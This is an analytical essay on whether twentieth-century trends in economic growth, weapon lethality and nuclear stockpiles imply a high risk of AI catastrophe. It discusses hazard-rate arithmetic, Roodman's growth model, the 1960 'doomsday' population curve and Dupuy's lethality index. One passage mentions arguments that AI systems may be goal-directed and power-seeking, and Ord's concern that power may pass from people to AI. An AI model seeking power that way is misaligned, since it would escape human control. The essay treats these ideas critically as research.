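# Do twentieth-century trends in growth and risk imply a very high risk of catastrophe from AI?

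## What is the argument from twentieth-century trends?

Some writers argue from twentieth-century trends that humanity runs a very high risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe. During that century people became far more able to produce and to destroy, and after 1945 serious scientists and statesmen began to ask whether a war could end human history. These writers treat the changes as one trend, extend it forward, and add the acceleration that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring. Most of the argument is older than modern AI and concerns technology in general.

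### Von Neumann and Sagan

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, 1955) that the danger came from the pace of progress itself. The industrial revolution had brought more energy, finer control and faster communication. Human habits and reaction times did not speed up to match, so people mostly used the extra speed to do things on a larger scale in the same time. While there was still room to expand, expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By the middle of the twentieth century, that room was running out. Even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small to survive a major military defeat, and a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann attributed the crisis to "the rapidity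 of progress", its probable further acceleration, and the fact that its effects had become global.

Von Neumann saw no way to keep the useful technologies and drop the dangerous ones, because the dangerous techniques are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. A ban would have to hold worldwide, and any authority strong enough to enforce it would already have settled the international conflicts that made it necessary. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he thought people could rely only on a long series of small, correct decisions. He took some hope from humanity's record of coming through earlier tests, but gave no probability of disaster. The essay's diagnosis has held up better than its forecasts. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably intervene in the climate on a vast scale, and neither happened.

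The astronomer Carl Sagan added the idea of a gap between power and prudence. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) he imagined a story repeated on many planets, in which a species discovers science, gains world-altering powers, and either limits their use and passes through a "time of perils" or perishes. The phrase now names the disputed hypothesis that existential risk is high today but will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, adopts Sagan's diagnosis that humans have become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Sagan's picture is weak evidence, because it describes many civilisations and we have observed only one. Sagan himself resisted the gloomiest version, in which all technical civilisations destroy themselves, which would explain why we see no others. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist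 about science and technology?*, quotes him in 1978 calling such despair "quite premature".

### The premises

In its usual modern form the argument runs as follows.

1. Human power, meaning the ability to change the world on purpose, grew quickly, and especially so in the twentieth century.
2. Existential risk grew with it, most visibly in 1945, when the first atomic bomb exploded.
3. AI will increase human power again, and faster than earlier technologies did.
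4. The link between power and risk will hold for this new power too, unless something else changes, such as the quality of institutions or defences.
5. So existential risk will rise steeply unless something changes.

Ord's version has all of these parts. He thinks that in 1945 humanity first became a greater threat to itself than nature was, and he expects the risk to rise with each century of technological progress unless people make serious efforts to protect themselves. He does not think extinction is inevitable or even the most likely outcome. Nielsen draws the same idea as two curves, one for the good that individuals and small groups can do and one for the harm. He thinks superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would abruptly change the slope of both curves.

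The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which writers often leave unstated. The first two premises describe two quantities that rose over the same period. A forecast also requires that risk depend on power, and that it continue to do so at levels of power nobody has yet seen. Von Neumann's account supplies a mechanism, but one that makes the trend hard to extrapolate. If geographical expansion absorbed the dangers of industry until the earth ran out of room, then risk would have stayed low for some two centuries as power grew, and then risen sharply. One such change is little basis for predicting how risk will change as power grows further.

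To conclude that the risk is very high, the argument needs a starting level as well as a rising trend. A risk that rises tenfold from one in 100,000 is still only one in 10,000. Ord gives a starting level, with best guesses of about one in a hundred for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first, but these are overall judgements that he did not extrapolate from a trend.

### Existential and ordinary catastrophes

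An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Besides extinction, Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia, such as an inescapable worldwide totalitarian regime. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period, so "a one in six risk" is incomplete without a period such as "this century". Any lesser catastrophe is an ordinary catastrophe. Examples are the two world wars and, in Ord's judgement, a nuclear war with North Korea, whose arsenal is less than 1 per cent the size of the American or Russian one.

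These trends can move in different directions. Life expectancy has more than doubled since the industrial revolution, to 72 years, so the everyday benefits of technology have far outweighed its everyday harms. Over part of the same period, the nuclear powers built arsenals that might, in the worst case, starve most of the world. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ord pointed out that there have been too few generations of technological progress to know what its once-a-century events look like. Ordinary harm can therefore decline for a long time while the chance of something far worse grows. Deaths in war could also climb for decades without any existential risk, provided that no war could kill everyone or permanently wreck civilisation. Even the risks of extinction and existential catastrophe need not move together, since a technology could make a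 permanent dictatorship more likely but extinction less likely.

What connects an ordinary catastrophe to an existential one is a conditional probability. For nuclear war:

P(existential catastrophe through nuclear war) = P(nuclear war) × P(the war permanently ruins humanity's prospects, given that it happens)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of nuclear war is one in three and the chance that such a war would cause permanent ruin is one in a hundred. The chance of both is then one in 300. Ord warns against skipping the second factor. He writes that equating a close call with nuclear war to a close call with the end of humanity is "a large and needless exaggeration". Close calls are evidence about how likely war is, but they provide almost no evidence about how likely a war is to cause permanent ruin.

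Premise 2 is a different kind of claim from premise 1 because existential catastrophes, unlike economic output, can't be counted. None has happened, and no one would be left to record an extinction. Any curve of existential risk over the twentieth century is therefore based on someone's estimates.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

To turn such estimates into a forecast, writers borrow a tool from the study of survival times. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, plot it as a curve over time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. If δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

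S(T) = e^(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt)

or, in words, e raised to minus the cumulative risk.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for a century. Cumulative risk is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The chance of survival is e^−0.1, about 90.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because the danger in later years matters only if humanity reaches them. Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed 1, and the gap between it and the probability of catastrophe widens over longer periods. At the same hazard rate, a thousand years gives a cumulative risk of 1 and a 63% probability of catastrophe.

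The trend enters through the shape of the curve. Take three worlds that all start at 0.1% a year:

| Path of the hazard rate | Cumulative risk over 100 years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 25 years | 0.54 | 42% |
| Constant | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| Halves every 25 years | 0.034 | 3.3% |

All three paths start with the same hazard rate. They differ only in how the rate is assumed to change afterwards, which is what the argument from trends is supposed to establish. The formula also implies, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress, that a constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run, because the area under the curve grows without limit. Lasting survival is possible only if the rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total area finite.

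### Time, level of technology, or steps of invention

People who speak of "the trend" may have any of three answers in mind about what drives the hazard rate, and each answer leads to a different forecast.

The crudest approach is to plot risk against the date and extend the line. This is sensible for natural dangers such as asteroids, which strike at a rate that doesn't depend on human inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural hazard rate below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century. For human-made dangers, the date is only a proxy for some other factor that changed over time. Extending the line assumes that this factor will keep changing on its past schedule, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3, in which AI disrupts that schedule.

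On another view, risk depends on the level of technology. This "state risk" persists for as long as the world stays at a given level, so it adds up over time. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example, since each year in which they exist brings some chance of war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well drop, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the new biological hazards again, and if the century were replayed enough times, a catastrophe would presumably occur.

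Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from developing or introducing a new technology. The EA Forum's short reference entry *State vs. step risk* gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step, and says the distinction appears to originate in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The total risk depends on the number of steps, but generally not on how long they take. The economist Charles Jones has a "Russian roulette" model of this kind, in which each dangerous experiment is one pull of the trigger. If a hundred inventions each carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5%, whether they take a century or a decade.

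A reader's comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* distinguishes these views by imagining that growth stops for a thousand years. If risk is state risk and the rate stays at 0.1% a year, the probability of catastrophe over the pause is the 63% calculated above. If it is transition risk, the hazard rate drops close to zero, because nobody is inventing anything dangerous. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend by calendar date would predict that risk keeps rising throughout the pause, even though nothing had changed.

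The twentieth-century record fits each of these views, because the date advanced, the level of technology rose and inventions accumulated all at once. Real risks are probably a mixture, with nuclear weapons closer to a state risk and the arrival of advanced AI closer to a transition risk. A trend in state risk from nuclear weapons is poor evidence about the size of a transition risk from AI, which weakens the inference.

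None of these simple versions includes von Neumann's worry about pace. He asked whether people could make the necessary adjustments "with the necessary speed". In terms of transition risk, he feared that each step becomes more dangerous when the steps come closer together. In the roulette model, acceleration only makes the same trigger pulls happen sooner, but if von Neumann was right, it also makes each pull more likely to be fatal.

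### An argument without goals

The more familiar case for AI risk starts from claims about what AI systems will be like. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) outlines this case in order to criticise it. The first premise is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. A common next step is the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of this thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the case for AI risk.

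The argument from trends does not depend on that dispute. Alex Flint's essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) deliberately leaves out agency and goals and relies on the record of rapid gains in human power. Nielsen likewise holds that control is the wrong focus, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm if it served a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. A reader who finds rogue machines far-fetched can still accept every premise, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

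The argument includes no mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Without one, we can't judge how large the risk is or which precautions would reduce it. The twentieth-century record also consists entirely of people gaining power and sometimes misusing it. Ord believes the main danger from AI may instead be that power passes from people to something else, and the twentieth century has no precedent for that from which to extrapolate.

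## How fast did productive capacity grow, and where does the curve lead?

The first premise of the argument from trends is that human power grew quickly, especially in the twentieth century. No one measures power directly. The closest proxy with a long record is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. It is rough because it counts a dollar spent on vaccines the same as a dollar spent on warheads.

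### The twentieth century

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives gross world product from prehistory to 2019, in 1990 dollars. It has no output figure for 1900, so the nearest starting point is 1913. From then until 2000, gross world product rose a little over thirteenfold, from $2.8 trillion to $36.8 trillion, which is growth of 3.0% a year, or a doubling every 23 years. Population more than tripled over the same period, so output per person grew more slowly, from $1,543 to $6,057, which is 1.6% a year, or a doubling every 44 years.

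Starting in 1900 hardly changes the result. The website Human Progress puts average world growth since 1900 at slightly more than 3% a year. Its article *Global income is rising* uses the estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, on which most long-run series depend. In those estimates, output per person (in different dollars) rose from $2,180 in 1900 to $13,172 in 2008, or 1.7% a year.

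Growth varied widely around these averages. In Roodman's series, output grew by 1.8% a year from 1913 to 1950, through two world wars and the Depression, then by 4.9% a year until 1973, and by 3.1% a year for the rest of the century. The gains were also shared unequally between countries. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) reports that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820, and more than thirty times as wealthy by 1950.

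### The choice of window

A forecaster who looks only at the last century will expect steady growth of a few per cent a year. Human Progress gives two such forecasts. In a middle-of-the-road scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the world economy grows by about 2% a year and reaches about $600 trillion by 2100. If growth instead stayed at its average since 2000, 2.8% a year, the total would be $1.1 quadrillion, almost twice as much. Growth does not speed up in either forecast.

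A longer window suggests something else. These rates come from Roodman's series:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 830 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 2000 | 3.0% | 23 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 years |

If the trend in this table continued, doubling times would keep shrinking. The Slate Star Codex post *1960* plotted a similar series and found doubling times heading towards zero early in the twenty-first century. But growth was less smooth than the table suggests. When the years are divided differently, output doubled about every 950 years between 5000 BCE and 1 CE, but only about every 1,600 years in the next millennium.

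### An equation for acceleration

Most of the debate concerns one short equation:

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B expresses how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. For any B above 0, growth is superexponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, reads an older world output series by the economist Brad DeLong roughly this way. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with output, but less than proportionally. With B at 0.55, for example, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

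Every B above zero also leads to infinite output at a definite date. Take B = 1 and suppose that the first doubling takes 20 years. The economy is then growing twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 10 years, the one after it 5, and so on. However many doublings one adds, the total never passes 40 years. With a smaller B the doubling times shrink more slowly, but each is still a fixed fraction of the one before, and a series that shrinks in this way has a finite sum. Solving the equation gives the exact wait:

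years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The curve still reaches infinity if B is small, but it takes longer. At a current growth rate of 3%, it takes 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

The usual explanation for why growth responds to size is that people can share ideas without using them up. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but any number can copy its design. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and in a poor farming society more food keeps more people alive. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993, assuming that income per person stayed near subsistence, so that every gain in output became a gain in population. Roodman reports that Kremer fitted the model to a million years of population estimates ending in 1960 and found a B of 1.22.

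### Roodman's fit

Roodman wrote his paper while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. Kremer had drawn a smooth curve and added an error to each point. Roodman improved on this by modelling random shocks that hit the economy at every moment and feed into later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path by centuries. The equation therefore gives a spread of possible later levels for any starting level. Roodman searched for the values of s, B and two other constants that made each historical figure most likely, given the one before it. He gave the ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones.

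His preferred version uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year of infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct. With other choices of data, the median year ranged from 2041 to 2073.

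The equation fits most of the record well, and the real series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The fit is worst in the last two centuries, which matter most for a forecast. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plain-language account, describes fitting the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulating forward. Actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and similar tests for 1870 and 1913 also gave results above the 90th. Results since 1990 have fallen at low percentiles. The equation also fails badly for output per person. When it is fitted to that series and started in 10,000 BCE, the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

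With Roodman's constants and 2019 output, the equation gives a growth rate of about 7% a year, about twice the actual rate in the 2010s. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from the actual rate, the formula for the wait puts the infinity at about 2070 instead of the mid-2040s. So even someone who accepts the ten-thousand-year pattern has reason to doubt the earlier date.

Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. He notes that innovations arrive in steps and take time to spread, and that the earth receives a limited flow of energy. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable. Standard growth models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input, usually technology, grows steadily by itself. Once technology and the other inputs all depend on output, the economy in the model tends either to grow explosively or to decay.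 When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, the explosive growth turned into a collapse.

The collapse in Roodman's model is the closest the growth literature comes to supporting the argument about catastrophe, but the support is limited. The collapse follows from a depletion rate that Roodman chose for illustration, and nobody in the model changes course as resources run low. The model makes a wide range of futures easier to take seriously, but it does not estimate how likely the bad ones are.

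### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, challenged the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel also examined archaeological datasets that economists had not used, and found that the best-grounded ones conflicted at least weakly with a smooth acceleration. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view a single transition from one kind of economy to another explains that at least as well as a ten-thousand-year trend.

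The way researchers build these series supports his complaint. Maddison wrote in *The World Economy* (2003) that the most comprehensive evidence before 1820 is for population. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2025) joins three datasets by using the growth rates of the older ones to extend the newer ones backwards. Roodman sets income at $400 a head in 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills most gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. The early part of the output curve therefore mostly reflects population estimates, which are partly guesses.

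Roodman tested the effect of such errors by scaling the early figures down and then up, adjusting older figures more. B ranged only from 0.49 to 0.62, and the median year from 2050 to 2043. But each test shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so the results are less informative about separate errors in particular centuries, which could create or hide an acceleration.

In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman argued that much of the criticism targeted the claim that B equals 1, whereas any B above zero implies that growth accelerates and output reaches infinity at a finite date. He also asked for an explicit statistical model of the alternative, because without one nobody can tell which account fits better. He accepted that growth may have come in episodes, since he had been unable to explain the Industrial Revolution as noise in his own tests. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher,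 commented on Garfinkel's post that a history of three separate growth rates has more adjustable parts than a smooth curve and fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition spread over several centuries would also look like acceleration while it lasted.

Even if growth sped up in separate jumps, the future will not necessarily be calmer. The economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sequence of exponential eras, each much faster than the last. He then extrapolated from the jumps and, as Roodman recounts, suggested that in the next era output would double in a matter of days. So few jumps are a very weak basis for a forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth to argue that this century may be the most important in history, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems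 fair, because the early data are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration or rule one out.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best test of such a curve comes from population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, started from the observation that animals in a confined space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, multiply more slowly as they become crowded. Humans, they suggested, can talk and so form coalitions against nature, which means that greater numbers might speed their growth up. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula:

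population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the notation above, B is almost exactly 1, and the typical error was 7%. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper gives the date as Friday, 13 November. It says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death." By its calculation, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence available to him.

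Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted to intensify the debate over population control, and Time reported that he did not expect an infinite number of people. Even so, the curve predicted population well for decades. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Brad Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. Population and the curve diverged around 2000. For 2019 the formula gives 23 billion people, about three times the true number. World population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

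Population growth fell behind the forecast long before the total population did. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. By 1994 the formula required growth of 3.0% a year, but the actual rate was about 1.5%. The total stayed close to the curve only because a change in the growth rate takes decades to affect it much. Roodman's own curve now shows the same warning sign, because it requires growth about twice as fast as the actual rate.

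In Kremer's loop, extra output leads to more people, who then produce more ideas. Since about 1960, extra output has mostly made people richer instead. Parents had fewer children as they grew richer, even though food and space had not run out, and births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation Roodman cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so families put more into each child and had fewer of them. The growth of world output has also slowed, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to between 3% and 4% since.

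### How AI could restore the loop

Roodman gives a simple example of the loop when investment raises every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, just as adding a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

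In the real economy, labour is no longer part of this process, because investment no longer increases the population. That weakens the feedback loop, and if new ideas also become harder to find, the acceleration can stop. Growth then depends on how fast the number of researchers rises. This may be why growth in rich countries has been so steady. But Roodman points out that population growth in the United States has fallen fourfold since the 1820s, while output per person has kept growing at about 1.7% a year.

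AI could again make it possible to increase the supply of labour through investment. If an AI system can do the work of an engineer or a scientist, a company can add workers by buying chips and electricity. Those workers raise output, and some do research that makes the next AI systems cheaper and more capable. This is the old feedback loop between population and output, with AI systems in place of children. It could run much faster, because building a data centre takes far less time than raising a generation.

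The change could be hard to see at first. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. While it is 1% of the total, it adds at most one percentage point to annual growth. Once it reaches 10%, it adds at least five points, and a year or two later it adds at least ten. These figures hold only if the automated part can keep expanding without waiting for the rest of the economy. If people are still needed for some steps, or if energy or raw materials run short, those constraints would slow growth in the whole economy.

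This mechanism is a better reason to expect acceleration than any of the fitted curves, and it also underlies the claim that AI will compress a century of progress into a decade. But twentieth-century trends provide little evidence for it. The world economy's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, so anyone who extended the trend of the century's last decades would predict no acceleration. The third premise, that AI will increase human power faster than earlier technologies did, therefore has to rest on what AI systems can do.

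### What economists expect

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect on growth expect far less than explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares some of these forecasts with a trend of 2.07% a year for the world economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.12 percentage points to that rate. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will raise world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year.

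Estimates of this kind usually multiply the share of work that AI can help with by the saving on that work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which draws on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, shows how much the result depends on the saving. It assumes that 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI and that labour makes up 57% of costs. Combining those shares with the average productivity gain of 27% that Acemoglu had used, from early studies of call-centre workers and writers, gives growth of about 3% over a decade. The paper projects that models will keep improving, uses an average gain of 175%, and arrives at 20%, or about 1.8 percentage points a year. That is a large effect, but the method counts only savings on existing tasks and leaves out any speeding up of research by AI, which is where the feedback loop would start.

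*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists gave an average probability of 14% to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If that happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, which would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be with 2.5% growth.

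AI experts expected faster growth under the same scenario, 3.7% by 2030 and 5.3% by 2050, as Morningstar reports in *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The American postwar boom averaged about 4%. Growth of 5.3% would double the economy every 13 years, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is still below the 7% that Roodman's curve implied for the whole world in 2019. The scenario specifies what AI can do, so the gap between the two groups reflects different views of how such systems would affect the economy. The study traces most of the disagreement among its experts to that question.

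## How fast did destructive power grow, and did deaths grow with it?

World output grew thirteenfold between 1913 and 2000. Over roughly the same period, weapons designers went from the machine gun to the hydrogen bomb, which has about 50,000 times the killing power on the best-known scale. But a weapon endangers people only if someone builds it and might use it, so it makes sense to look separately at what weapons could do, how many of them states kept, and how many people died.

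### A score for every weapon

In 1964 the US Army commissioned a study of how increases in the killing power of weapons had changed warfare. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and military historian, led the work. The result, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), lists 18 major advances from the long Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb. Ten of them date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It also gives each important weapon a score, the theoretical lethality index, which is a product of six factors:

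index = strikes per hour × people hit per strike × share of hits that disable × range factor × accuracy × reliability

The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the effective range in thousands of yards, so quadrupling the range only doubles the amount added to 1. A swordsman can strike 100 times an hour, hits one man at a time and disables him with one blow in five. The other factors are all 1, so the sword scores 100 × 0.2 = 20. The American Springfield rifle of 1903 fires 600 times an hour, disables with 80% of its hits, and has a range factor of 1.89, an accuracy of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95, which gives it a score of 778.

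For shells and bombs, Dupuy's group divided the area of the burst by four square feet, the space it allowed each soldier in a packed formation. For tanks and aircraft, it added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the speed in miles per hour, and gave a bonus for the ability to survive a hit.

| Weapon | Lethality index |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
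| Longbow | 34 |
| Eighteenth-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-nineteenth-century rifle | 154 |
| Springfield rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| French 75 mm field gun | 340,000 |
| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | 48,550,000 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

The early arquebus scores 10 and the seventeenth-century musket 19, so for a long time hand-held guns were no deadlier by this measure than swords. The steep rise began in the mid-nineteenth century. The index rose by a factor of 850,000 in the half-century or so between the Springfield rifle and the one-megaton bomb.

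The index is much too crude to give a growth rate. The nuclear scores cover blast alone and leave out heat, radiation and the means of delivery. The figure for the one-megaton bomb is the number of men who would fit, at four square feet each, into a circle with a radius of 5.5 miles. That is about a fifth of everyone alive in 1964, packed more densely than any real target. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization admitted that it had chosen several of the inputs arbitrarily, including the one blow in five and the constant in the range factor. When Dupuy's group published revised scores in 1986, the First World War machine gun fell from 12,730 to 3,463 and the fighter-bomber of the same war from 229,200 to 31,909, while the one-megaton bomb hardly changed. According to an account on the website of The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, Dupuy knew that the method was arbitrary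 but thought that applying it consistently to historical battles would compensate. Errors of this size matter little on a scale that runs from 20 to more than 600 million, but they would matter a great deal in fitting a curve and extending it.

### Deadlier weapons, lower daily losses

*Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) found that daily casualty rates in battle fell as weapons improved. Around 1630, the winning army had 15% of its soldiers killed or wounded in an average day of battle, and the losing army had 30%. By about 1848 the figures were 8% and 15%, and they fell much further in the twentieth century. A reader commenting on Lawrence's *Dispersion versus Lethality* estimated from Dupuy's chart that the rates in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war were roughly 2% and 3%.

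The main reason is that soldiers spread out. Dupuy and colleagues estimated the ground that an army of 100,000 men occupied in different periods, and added up the index for all its weapons:

| Period | Area (sq km) | Combined index (millions) | Index per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 20 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
| American Civil War | 26 | 14.3 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 250 | 233 | 0.94 |
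| Second World War | 2,750 | 1,281 | 0.47 |
| 1973 Arab–Israeli war | 3,500 | 1,650 | 0.47 |

Between antiquity and 1973, the killing power of such an army rose about 800-fold, but the space it occupied rose 3,500-fold, from 10 square metres per soldier to 35,000. Armies also fought at longer distances and made more use of cover. Lawrence, who directs The Dupuy Institute, concludes that these changes have more than offset the improvement in weapons.

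Armies spread out too slowly to offset deadlier weapons, so killing power per square metre more than tripled between Napoleon's time and the First World War. In the 1850s a new kind of rifle bullet raised the infantryman's effective range from under 200 metres to more than 1,000. Generals kept sending men forward in close lines, and casualty rates doubled in the major wars of 1861 to 1871. The 1964 study found that armies typically needed about 20 years to learn to use a new weapon properly. That delay had stayed roughly constant for a century, even though new weapons were arriving faster. This is some evidence for von Neumann's worry that people do not adjust faster when invention speeds up.

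A falling daily rate is also a poor guide to how many people die in a war. Twentieth-century battles lasted for weeks or months, armies were far larger, and the rates leave out civilians. Roland writes in *Technology and War* that the First World War caused more casualties in under five years than all the wars of the nineteenth century. The decline in the daily rate also depends on what one counts. A table in the 1964 study gives losses in intensive fighting as 20.5% in the First World War and 18% in the Second, compared with 14% in the American Civil War. But the world war figures cover single days of very hard fighting, so they can't fairly be compared with averages for whole battles.

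The reassuring pattern may not hold for nuclear weapons. The 1964 study suggested as a rule of thumb that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its combined index in millions, while staying close enough for its reserves to reach any part of the front within about four hours. Two one-megaton bombs have a higher combined index than all the weapons of a Second World War corps of 100,000 men. An army that spread out enough to survive many such bombs might be too scattered to fight, and a city can't spread out. Some of Dupuy's contemporaries expected people to learn to cope with nuclear weapons, as they had with the crossbow and the machine gun. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization replied that no law of nature guarantees this, and called the bomb "a discontinuity of unprecedented magnitude".

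Dupuy later stood by this exception. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* quotes him as saying that no other new weapon had changed the conduct of war before armies built new tactics around it. He added that nobody yet knew the exception's full significance, because no war had tested it. So the four centuries of battle data, which are the best evidence that people adapt to deadlier weapons, do not cover the weapons that first made a human-caused existential catastrophe seem possible.

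### Warheads since 1945

At the end of 1945 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs and no other country had any. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). In January 2026 it had about 12,187, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The number of warheads fell by about 83% in forty years, while world output more than tripled.

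Warhead counts are an imperfect measure of destructive capacity, because some warheads are hundreds of times as powerful as others and governments keep the exact numbers secret. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns of both problems. Total explosive yield would be a better measure, but figures for it are scarcer. Roland puts the combined arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union at more than 5,000 megatons (five billion tons of TNT), without giving a year. Figures that the US Department of Energy declassified in the 1990s show that the yield of the American stockpile peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960 and had dropped to about 2,400 by 1994. More accurate missiles had made the largest bombs unnecessary, so the American total began to fall while the world's warhead count was still rising.

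Nuclear weapons, the most destructive technology of the century, did not grow along with the economy, which is a problem for the argument from trends. Stockpiles rose rapidly for a few decades, and then governments decided to dismantle most of them. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend from 1945 to 1985 would have greatly overestimated later stockpiles.

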